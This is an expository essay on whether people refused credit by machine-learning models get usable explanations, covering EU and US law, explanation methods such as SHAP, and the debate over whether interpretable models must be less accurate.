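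The directive also limits lenders to relevant and accurate information about a person's finances, and to only as much of it as the loan requires. This limit makes an explanation more useful, because an applicant who learns that the bank considered whether her phone was charged can argue that the bank broke a rule, rather than only that the practice seemed absurd.

Article 86 of the AI Act also covers other fields, including employment and education. It applies to decisions based on a high-risk system's output, whether or not a person was involved. Górski thinks it does not apply to credit scoring, because it makes an exception where another EU law already provides the right to an explanation. But the exception holds only "to the extent" that the other law provides that right, so Article 86 might still apply if the directive did not entitle someone to learn the main elements of a decision.

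It is doubtful that anyone can use Article 86 yet. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that an amendment adopted in July postponed the main duties for listed high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, they start on 2 August 2028. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, so it may have applied since August 2026. But the amended *Article 113 Entry into Force and Application* also postpones the provisions that classify systems as high-risk, and without them it is unclear which systems Article 86 covers.

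The CJEU has not yet interpreted the article either. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the information must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. Metikoš hopes that courts will go further and read the article as requiring interpretable models in high-stakes cases. The article does not state this requirement, and he accepts that such a reading would be a radical change of approach.

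### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must either state its reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. This duty applies whether a person or a model made the decision, and neither text contains an exception for complicated models. The reasons must be specific, so a lender cannot simply say that the applicant failed to reach the required score.

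The official commentary on Regulation B requires less detail than the CJEU does. A lender need not say how or why a factor counted against someone, and "length of residence" is an acceptable reason. Even that short reason could help people the bank wrongly refused after a recent move, because they would know what to dispute. A lender must also disclose the real reason even when its connection with repayment is unclear, which would include whether the applicant's phone was charged.

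The commentary allows a lender to select the reasons by comparing the applicant with people who scored at or just above the threshold, or with all applicants. The same choice of reference affects Shapley values. In the loan example, the nearest approved applicant scores 0.70 and differs from the refused applicant only in having low debt, so a bank using that comparison would give debt as the only reason. A bank comparing her with the average applicant would give both debt and job. Both letters would be lawful, but the second might lead her to look for a job that would not get her the loan.

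Outside credit, US courts have sometimes accepted much less explanation. Górski cites the Wisconsin case Loomis, where the courts let the calculation behind COMPAS stay secret because the decision had a separate rationale.

### Scoring explanation methods against the AI Act

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul tried to work out which explanation methods best suit Article 86. On their reading, an explanation must include the features that influenced the output and no others, change little when the input changes slightly, and be short. Resistance to manipulation counts for half as much as each of these. Sovrano and colleagues turned their ratings into scores between 0 and 1 for faithfulness, robustness and simplicity, and averaged the three. SHAP came first:

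(1.00 + 0.80 + 0.60) / 3 = 0.80

Anchors scored 0.68. RuleSHAP, which uses SHAP to choose a set of rules, scored 0.67, as did DiCE, a method for finding counterfactuals. LIME scored 0.40 by the same formula.

Changing the legal weights by up to 0.2 did not alter the ranking, which depends more on the ratings. If SHAP had received 3 out of 5 for faithfulness instead of full marks, its total would have been 0.67 and Anchors would have come first. There is some reason to give SHAP a lower rating, because when it compares the refused applicant with someone who also has a long credit history, it gives her history a score of 0, although the formula counts it. She could easily conclude that the bank had not used her credit history, and the CJEU wants people to be able to understand, among other things, which information was used.

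Sovrano and colleagues say that a high score does not prove compliance. None of the ten methods can supply everything Article 86 requires, because they explain a model's output and the article also covers the system's role in the procedure. At the bank that uses loan officers, someone would have to write the part of the explanation saying that the model did not approve the applicant automatically and that an officer then made the decision, because SHAP could not provide it.

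### Justification instead of explanation

Górski concludes that the output of these methods should not go to consumers without further work. He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, which is how someone reached a conclusion, and the context of justification, which is the case they can make for it. A judge has to set out the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them, but nobody expects her to describe her moods or the firing of her neurons. She may consult an expert, but she cannot justify a ruling merely by saying that the expert decided it. Górski thinks a bank should not be able to rely on a credit score that way either.

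His argument has three steps:

1. Explanation methods arose to meet the needs of developers.
2. Consumers need knowledge that they can act on to protect their interests.
3. Raw output from these methods, or a bare statement that the lender used AI, does not give them that knowledge.

He calls current practice a "regulatory fiction" in which companies formally comply but people learn nothing useful. In studies he cites, including his own, lawyers who saw text with the most influential passages highlighted were unsure how to interpret it. This supports the third step, since most loan applicants would presumably find such output at least as hard to interpret.

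A justification, however, can be persuasive without giving the real reason for the decision. Suppose the bank's model refused someone because she had recently moved, and the bank then wrote her a letter about her high debts. The letter could state accurate facts, cite the contract and argue well, but it would not describe the principles the bank actually applied. Górski suggests that language models could one day draft justifications from the case file and the output of explanation methods, which would make convincing letters easy to produce. But he wants the legal right to cover technical explanations as well as justifications, so that the bank would have to find out what its model did before defending the result.

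### Evidence the rights already reach

People arguably already have a right to most of the evidence they need to challenge a decision, if they use the laws together. The evidence that can overturn a decision often lies outside the explanation. The simplest example is evidence that the data was wrong. The CJEU noted that people can check their data under the general right of access in Article 15 and then have mistakes corrected. CK was also entitled to see the credit profile that Dun & Bradstreet had actually sent to the phone company.

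An applicant can use the right to give their point of view to mention a relative who will guarantee the loan, and the right to human intervention means that a person has to consider it. Telling applicants how different data would have changed the result gives them some of the what-if access that Freiesleben and colleagues recommend, although the organisation still chooses which changes to report.

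No provision clearly requires a bank to train 100 equally good models and tell an applicant how many would have approved her, and she cannot demand other people's files. Each creditworthy person whom the bank refused after a house move could obtain an explanation of her own refusal, but somebody would have to compare the cases to see that the bank refused most people like her. A supervisory authority has the power to obtain the information for that comparison, but it needs enough staff to do so.

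## Whether readable models must be less accurate

A bank that uses a readable model to make lending decisions does not need a separate method to explain it, so applicants need not wonder whether the explanation accurately describes the model. The common objection is that readable models make more mistakes, so applicants would get clearer reasons but worse decisions.

### Rules, points and curves

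Older methods of building decision trees add one question at a time, choosing whichever helps most at that moment. As Rudin (2018) points out in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, they may end up with 200 conditions where 5 would have been just as accurate. Newer methods search for the set of rules that makes this sum as small as possible:

share of past cases the model gets wrong + λ × number of rules

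Here λ is the amount each rule adds to the sum. Suppose λ is 0.01 and a list of two rules gets 1,000 of a bank's 10,000 past loans wrong. A third rule that corrected 60 of those mistakes would lower the first part of the sum by 0.006 but raise the second by 0.01, so the computer would leave it out.

Checking every possible list would take far too long, but a program called CORELS uses mathematical shortcuts to rule out most of them without checking each one. It took less than a minute to find the best list for criminal records from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Rudin reports that its error rates on these records are similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Anyone who reads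 the list can see that it counts being male against young defendants, and can object to that.

A point score adds up small whole numbers, as doctors have long done by hand. One of Rudin's examples estimates the risk that someone will be arrested within three years of leaving prison. It gives one point for each of four facts, such as having at least two prior arrests or being aged 18 to 24, and takes a point away from people aged 40 or over. The total, s, converts into a probability:

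risk = 1 / (1 + e^(1 − s))

A 22-year-old with two prior arrests scores 2 if no other facts count, which corresponds to a risk of 73.1 per cent. A 45-year-old with the same record scores 0, a risk of 26.9 per cent. A computer chose both the facts and their points. The points had to be whole numbers from −10 to 10, and each extra fact added a penalty.

Additive models can follow the data more closely, because they replace each feature's points with a curve:

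score = β₀ + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_jk(x_j, x_k)

β₀ is a starting value, f_j is the curve for feature j, and the last sum covers any pairs of features that the model treats together. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a popular model of this kind. It builds the curves from thousands of tiny decision trees, each of which looks at one feature and corrects a little of the remaining error. It then adds the pairs that help most.

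Suppose a bank's additive model has a starting value of 0.4. For one applicant, the income curve gives −0.3, the curve for time in her job gives +0.2, and the debt curve gives −0.9, because she owes £12,000. Her total is −0.6, which the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−score)) converts to a 35 per cent chance of repaying. If she reduced her debt to £4,000 and nothing else changed, the debt curve would give +0.5. Her total would then be 0.8 and her chance of repaying 69 per cent, enough for a loan if the bank requires 65. Unless the model pairs debt with another feature, the same reduction in debt would add 1.4 to any applicant's total. She can therefore use the curve to plan, whereas she could not reliably use a Shapley value to predict the effect of a change.

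### The asthma rule

Caruana and colleagues describe a case in which asthma appeared to protect pneumonia patients, and it is the best-known argument for reading a model before using it. In the 1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. They compared the models by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. A neural network scored 0.86, and logistic regression scored 0.77.

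Nobody could see what the network had learned about asthma. The researchers discovered the problem through a rule-based model they had trained on the same records, which included a rule that asthma lowered the risk of death. Doctors knew that asthma raised the risk without intensive care. The network had probably learned the same pattern as the rule-based model. The researchers could have corrected the network for asthma, but they decided against using it on patients because they worried about other patterns that the rules had not revealed.

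In 2015 Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with an additive model that included pairs of features. It was about as accurate as the best black boxes they tried, and plain logistic regression was only slightly less accurate. The asthma pattern was visible in the new model, and a doctor could delete or redraw that term without changing the others.

A person still has to recognise that a pattern is wrong. Doctors spotted this one because they already knew that asthma was dangerous, but a loan officer may not know whether people who have just moved house are worse risks. Deleting a feature and retraining may not remove the pattern. If asthma is deleted but the records also mention wheezing, the model can learn the same pattern from wheezing.

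### When readable models stop being readable

Rudin cites a psychological estimate that people can keep seven items in mind at once, give or take two. A five-point score is within that limit, but an additive model of a spam dataset with 57 features has 57 curves and up to 1,596 pairs of features. Each curve is easy to read, but nobody could combine them all without a computer. The experiment with New York flats suggests that even eight weights may be too many.

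A short model is also hard to follow if its features mean little to the reader. In an example from Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), a bank refuses a loan partly because the applicant's "character" is too low. In *Improving Explanations*, the researchers asked people to rate how well they understood each feature in two datasets, one about telephone customers and the other about signs of smoking. They then took the ten most useful features in each dataset and kept the five that people understood best, and the resulting models remained accurate. But the raters were not necessarily people who would receive such explanations, and the researchers have not yet tested whether the new explanations help anyone.

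In two public-policy settings, Bell and colleagues (2022) tested how well people understood different models, for instance by asking them to predict a model's output or name its most important feature. Black boxes could be as easy to understand as supposedly readable models, partly because extra information about a model sometimes confused people. Bell and colleagues found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, but they did not find that readable models were easier to explain either. The result challenges both sides of the dispute, which usually classify models as readable or opaque by type without checking what people understand. Buijsman relies partly on this study when he doubts the trade-off.

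### Breiman and Rudin

Breiman's 2001 paper describing the Rashomon effect also contains a well-known statement of the trade-off. He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability but a B for prediction. He gave random forests, which combine many trees, an A+ for prediction but an F for interpretability. Breiman preferred the forests, and thought statisticians should use an accurate model first and then extract information from it.

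Rudin calls it a "myth" that there is necessarily a trade-off between accuracy and readability. Her claim mainly concerns structured data, meaning tables with meaningful columns such as age or income. She criticises a much-copied chart from the US defence research agency DARPA, which shows accuracy falling smoothly as models become easier to explain. The chart has no units and isn't based on data. She also thinks it would be unfair to compare a 1984 tree-building method with a 2018 neural network and conclude that readable models are worse.

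Much of Rudin's evidence comes from her own projects. When she helped to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Performance improved much more when the team studied the results and found errors in the data and false assumptions about how the records were produced. After several rounds of these corrections, the most accurate models were sparse ones. In a 2018 competition, the credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. Rudin's team entered an additive model instead and won a prize, and she reports that black boxes did no better on the data.

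Small models also give staff fewer chances to make clerical mistakes. If each factor has an independent 1 per cent chance of being entered wrongly, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 factors will contain at least one error, compared with about 5 per cent of forms with five factors. This difference would not show up in a test on clean data.

The grid example is weaker than it looks, because the team could have trained a black box on the corrected data too. It mainly supports reading the model during development, and Rudin recommends black boxes at that stage to find out how much accuracy is possible. She also says she has not yet met a high-stakes problem that needed a black box. Her experience covers health care, criminal justice, energy and finance, but she may have chosen those problems partly because readable models seemed promising there.

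### Why a simple model might exist

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) offer a mathematical reason to expect accurate simple models in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*. Their argument concerns the Rashomon set, the models that fit the same data about equally well:

1. On some datasets, a large number of complicated models are nearly as accurate as the best one.
2. Each of these has a simple model close to it, which gives nearly the same predictions.
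3. A small change in predictions causes only a small change in the measured error.
4. Some simple models are therefore nearly as accurate as the best complicated one.

Suppose the best complicated model has an error of 8.0 per cent, and any model with an error of up to 9.0 per cent counts as nearly as good. Another complicated model has an error of 8.3 per cent, and the nearest simple model's error differs from that by at most half a percentage point. The simple model's error is then at most 8.8 per cent, so it counts as nearly as good. If the difference could be two points, the simple model's error could be as high as 10.3 per cent, and it might not qualify.

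The larger the set of accurate models, the more likely it is to include a simple one. If 1,000 out of 100,000 models are accurate and someone picks 526 at random, the chance of picking at least one accurate model is about 99.5 per cent. If only 100 are accurate, it takes more than 5,000 picks to reach the same chance. Semenova and colleagues admit that this illustration is artificial, because nobody chooses simple models at random. The simple models might all lie in a part of the collection where no model is accurate.

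The argument therefore depends mostly on the second step, which is hardest to establish when "simple" means readable. One cited result concerns models that divide cases into boxes and give everyone in a box the same score, as a decision tree does. With a fixed grid of N boxes and d features, the guaranteed upper bound on error shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d), so with ten features, halving it takes 1,024 times as many boxes. Such a model may be mathematically simpler than a neural network but still far too large to read.

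The third step can also fail when error is measured by counting wrong decisions, because moving a score from 0.651 to 0.649 can turn a correct approval into a wrong refusal. Semenova and colleagues' theorem requires a smoother measure of error.

Nobody can check directly how many models will be accurate on future cases, but Semenova and colleagues suggest a simple indirect test. Developers can train several very different kinds of model, and if they all perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large and searching for a readable model is worthwhile. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) recommends the same rule of thumb. Semenova and colleagues also examined 52 public datasets, gradually allowing deeper trees or more complicated equations. In every dataset, the best model's error first fell and then levelled off. Extra complexity added little accuracy after that point, although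 the model may already have become hard to read by then.

Even if the argument succeeds, a readable model that is "nearly as accurate" can still make more mistakes than the most accurate model. With a margin of one percentage point, it can make 100 more in every 10,000 decisions and still belong to the Rashomon set.

### What a simpler form can miss

If every readable model also belongs to a larger class of models, the best model in the larger class must be at least as accurate as the best readable one. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (Schwartz, Berton and van Erven, 2026) makes the related point that simple models are readable only because they can express few patterns, so they cannot learn complicated ones. In practice, developers have limited data, and a flexible model may learn patterns that appear in that data only by chance. A readable model can then be more accurate on new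 cases, even though a better complicated model exists.

The loan formula with the 0.10 bonus for having both a steady job and low debt illustrates how much the restriction can matter. Without the bonus, the closest formula is the same as LIME's widest fit:

score = 0.375 + 0.15J + 0.25D + 0.10H

Every applicant's score is now wrong by 0.025, but a bank with a threshold of 0.65 would still make the same decisions. At a bank with a threshold of 0.61, two of the eight kinds of applicant would get loans that the original formula refused, because their scores rise from 0.60 to 0.625.

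An additive model without pairwise terms misses some patterns entirely. Suppose a lender's borrowers are paid weekly or monthly and repay in weekly or monthly instalments. All four combinations are equally common, and 90 per cent of borrowers repay when the two schedules match, compared with 50 per cent when they do not. Neither schedule alone predicts repayment, so the additive model gives every borrower a 70 per cent chance of repaying. A decision tree that splits on both schedules gives all four groups the right probability. Developers who try only one kind of readable model can easily mistake its limitations for those of readable models in general.

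### Measured differences

Selbæk and Hammer compared four kinds of black box with an additive model on eight yes/no prediction tasks, including spam, diabetes and wine quality, and repeated the tests on 20 random divisions of each dataset. The black boxes had an average AUC of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for an additive model without pairwise interactions and 0.883 for a linear model. Given 1,000 pairs of cases with different outcomes, the black boxes would rank about 917 correctly and the additive model about 900.

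The gap might be larger for someone who chose the best black box for each task, because 0.917 is the average of all four black boxes. It might be smaller for an EBM, because Selbæk and Hammer attribute the gap to interactions between features, and an EBM can include interactions between pairs of features. They left out a well-known German credit dataset because most of its columns contained only two values, so the result is not directly about lending.

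Selbæk and Hammer think their results are some evidence against Rudin's view. They turned the black boxes' SHAP explanations into a set of curves, added the curves up, and got a predictor with an AUC of 0.895. They infer that an institution can keep the black box's accuracy and give people explanations nearly as informative as the additive model. But those explanations are additive too, so they leave out the interactions that made the black box more accurate. If the bank refused an applicant because of an interaction, the explanation would omit it. Selbæk and Hammer accept that their measure does not settle questions of recourse or contestability.

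Kruschel and colleagues (2025) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning models on twenty tabular datasets. They found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability, a conclusion closer to Rudin's. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) calls this strong evidence against the trade-off. The two results are compatible, because a readable model can do equally well on many datasets even when the average gap is 0.017.

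Billa and colleagues' own study is much larger, but it cannot measure how much accuracy readable models lose, if any, because it includes no black boxes. It compares 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. On the 137 that involved predicting a quantity, EBMs and a method that searches for a short equation usually did best. On the 79 with yes/no outcomes, no method was consistently best. A bank would therefore have to try several readable models before concluding that it needed a black box. That takes computing time, since the methods that search most thoroughly for a small model were much slower to train.

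Readable models can also be built from a black box. *Translation of Black-Box Clinical Prediction Models into Standalone Transparent Nomograms* (2026) splits a black box's output into separate effects, discards the weaker ones and turns the rest into a nomogram, a chart for adding up points that doctors would use in place of the black box. On 9,255 heart-transplant cases from outside the training data, two of the readable models used for comparison, an EBM and a smoother additive model, had AUCs of 0.647 and 0.645. Scores this low suggest that the records leave out much of what determines how a patient fares. Rudin thinks simple models compete best on noisy problems of this kind.

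Newer black boxes may have widened the gap. TabPFN is a neural network pretrained on millions of artificial tables. In 2025 Hollmann and colleagues reported that it outperformed earlier methods by a wide margin on tables of up to 10,000 rows. The four black boxes Selbæk and Hammer tested were all older types, so the gap of 0.017 they found may understate how much accuracy a bank would now give up by choosing a readable model.

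### Photographs and text

Rudin's claim is more modest for photographs, where a short list of pixels would explain nothing because a single pixel has no meaning by itself. She describes neural networks that compare parts of a new photograph with parts of training photographs. Such a network might find that a bird's head resembles the head of a known clay-coloured sparrow and that its throat resembles another sparrow's throat. It then adds up the similarities for each species and chooses the species with the highest total. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the black boxes they were built from.

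The comparisons determine the answer, which is an advantage over a saliency map. A person can follow how the similarities lead to that answer. But an ordinary network calculates the similarities, and a person cannot see whether it matched two heads by their shape, their colour or the blurred leaves behind them.

Other image models first detect features that people have names for, such as the colour of a wing, and then use those features to classify the image. The second stage is often a small neural network. Schwartz and colleagues replaced one that had 60,000 parameters with a decision tree that applied at most eight tests to each bird. The tree classified 57 per cent of the birds itself and passed the rest to a black box, and the combined system was as accurate as the original. Here too, a person can read how the tree used the wing colour but not how the first stage detected it.

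For text, the evidence varies by task. The spam data in Selbæk and Hammer's study describes each email by 57 numbers, such as how often particular words occur, and an additive model can use these like any other tabular data. Word counts are not enough for the benefits office's letters. Nobody has built a fully readable model that handles ordinary language as well as a large language model does.

The office could still divide the work as the bird models do. A language model could extract facts from the letter, such as the claimant's savings and the date she lost her job, and the office could decide the claim by applying a short list of published rules to them. The claimant could not follow how the language model processed her letter, but she could check whether the savings figure was correct. This works only if people can specify in advance which facts the rules need.

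### Sending the hard cases to a black box

Schwartz and colleagues' trees can approve, refuse or defer, which means handing the case to a black box. Training looks for the tree that makes this sum as small as possible:

share of wrong decisions + λ × share of cases deferred

λ is now the price of giving up readability. Suppose 1,000 applicants reach the same endpoint of the tree. The tree would get 180 of them wrong and the black box 100. If λ is 0.05, deferring costs 100 + 50 = 150, which is less than 180, so the tree defers. If λ is 0.10, deferring costs 200 and the tree decides for itself.

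Developers can build an ordinary tree first and then choose which endpoints should pass cases to the black box. On 15 real datasets, this shortcut did about as well as two more elaborate methods, with average error rates within 0.6 percentage points of one another. Schwartz and colleagues prove that elaborate methods can improve on the shortcut only by a limited amount if the black box is about equally accurate for everyone.

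When the tree decides an application, the applicant gets an exact explanation, because everyone who gives the same answers to its questions gets the same decision. LIME does not guarantee this. Applicants whose cases the tree defers can learn why it deferred them, but not why the black box refused them. These applicants may well include the people with most reason to complain. If the tree defers everyone who has recently moved house because it cannot assess them, the bank will have clear reasons for everyone except that group. The bank could instead send deferred cases to loan officers, as in Buijsman's arrangement, if it has officers who judge them better than the tree does.

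### Criteria that people have to discover

In a 2026 article in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, Cordasco and Véliz argue that the conflict between accuracy and explanation is not unique to machines. They start from Vredenburgh's claim that people need explanations for informed self-advocacy. For that purpose, an explanation must be reliable (it tracks the truth) and verifiable (someone else can check it). They argue that these demands conflict with accuracy in open-ended decisions, where the criteria for a good choice have to be discovered rather than set beforehand. Requiring full explanations would then make decisions worse, so the interest in self-advocacy cannot by itself support a general right to such explanations.

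For example, if a philosophy department promises to hire whoever has published most, rejected candidates can check the result, but the department may miss the most original philosopher. If it instead reads the candidates' work and hires the person with the best ideas, it may choose better, but a rejected candidate cannot verify that the winner's ideas were better than hers.

The argument is less persuasive for loans. The bank knows what counts as success, because it records who repays. It has to discover which features predict repayment, but it can then write them down. Caruana and colleagues' additive model revealed patterns that no doctor had specified, and doctors could read them. Accuracy and readability still conflict only to the extent that some useful patterns are hard to write in a form people can check, and the comparisons on tabular data suggest that the resulting loss of accuracy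 is often small.

The loss may be greater for the philosophy department, but it is difficult to measure. There is no agreed record of which candidate was best, so nobody can count the department's mistakes under each procedure. This makes it hard to tell whether explanations would worsen its choices.

Vredenburgh could also reply that she does not ask for full explanations in such cases, since she accepts more abstract ones when the decision concerns one job among many. Cordasco and Véliz allow that institutions sometimes owe people full explanations for other reasons, such as legality, fairness and trust. The two sides may therefore agree about many decisions, including most loan refusals, but disagree about why the bank owes the applicant an explanation.

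### How many mistakes people would have to correct

Cordasco and Véliz's argument concerns the quality of decisions, which depends on what happens after the model produces its output. Suppose a black box would get 800 of 10,000 decisions wrong and a readable model 900. If people discover and correct 5 per cent of the black box's mistakes, 760 remain. The readable model ends up with fewer if people correct more than 140 of its 900 mistakes, or about 15.6 per cent. In general, the share they have to exceed is

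1 − (1 − c) × B / R

where B and R are the numbers of mistakes the black box and the readable model make, and c is the share of the black box's mistakes that people correct. The table keeps B at 800 and c at 5 per cent.

| Readable model's mistakes in 10,000 | Share that people must correct to break even |
|---|---|
| 810 | 6.2% |
| 900 | 15.6% |
| 1,000 | 24.0% |
| 1,200 | 36.7% |

These shares assume that reviewers never overturn a correct decision. If they overturned 200 of the readable model's 900 mistakes but also 70 of its correct decisions, 770 decisions would be wrong, and the black box would still lead to slightly fewer wrong decisions.

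Applicants can contribute only some of the corrections, because nobody complains about getting a loan. Suppose 400 of the 900 mistakes are refusals of people who would have repaid, and the other 500 are loans to people who will default. If all the corrections had to come from refused applicants, those applicants would have to get more than 140 of the 400 wrongful refusals overturned, or 35 per cent. That seems a lot to expect of people who mostly do not know the bank was wrong.

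In the experiments with flats, people who could see the model's weights were worse at noticing its biggest mistake, so the results give no reason to expect staff to make up the difference one case at a time. Developers have a better chance, since they can correct a fault for everyone it affects. In the earlier audit example, 128 of the 160 wrongful refusals involved people who had recently moved. A developer who found a large penalty for moving house in a readable model could investigate it and perhaps prevent most such mistakes at once, including next year's. Whether developers would correct over 10 percentage points more of a readable model's mistakes than of a black box's is an empirical question that the accuracy comparisons do not answer, because they measure only the model's output.

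Rudin suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. The ban would not apply here, because the readable model makes 900 mistakes and the black box 800, even if the readable model would lead to fewer after corrections. Her weaker proposal would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. A regulator would then know that the bank's black box made 100 fewer mistakes in 10,000 before any corrections, and could ask how many mistakes the bank had corrected.
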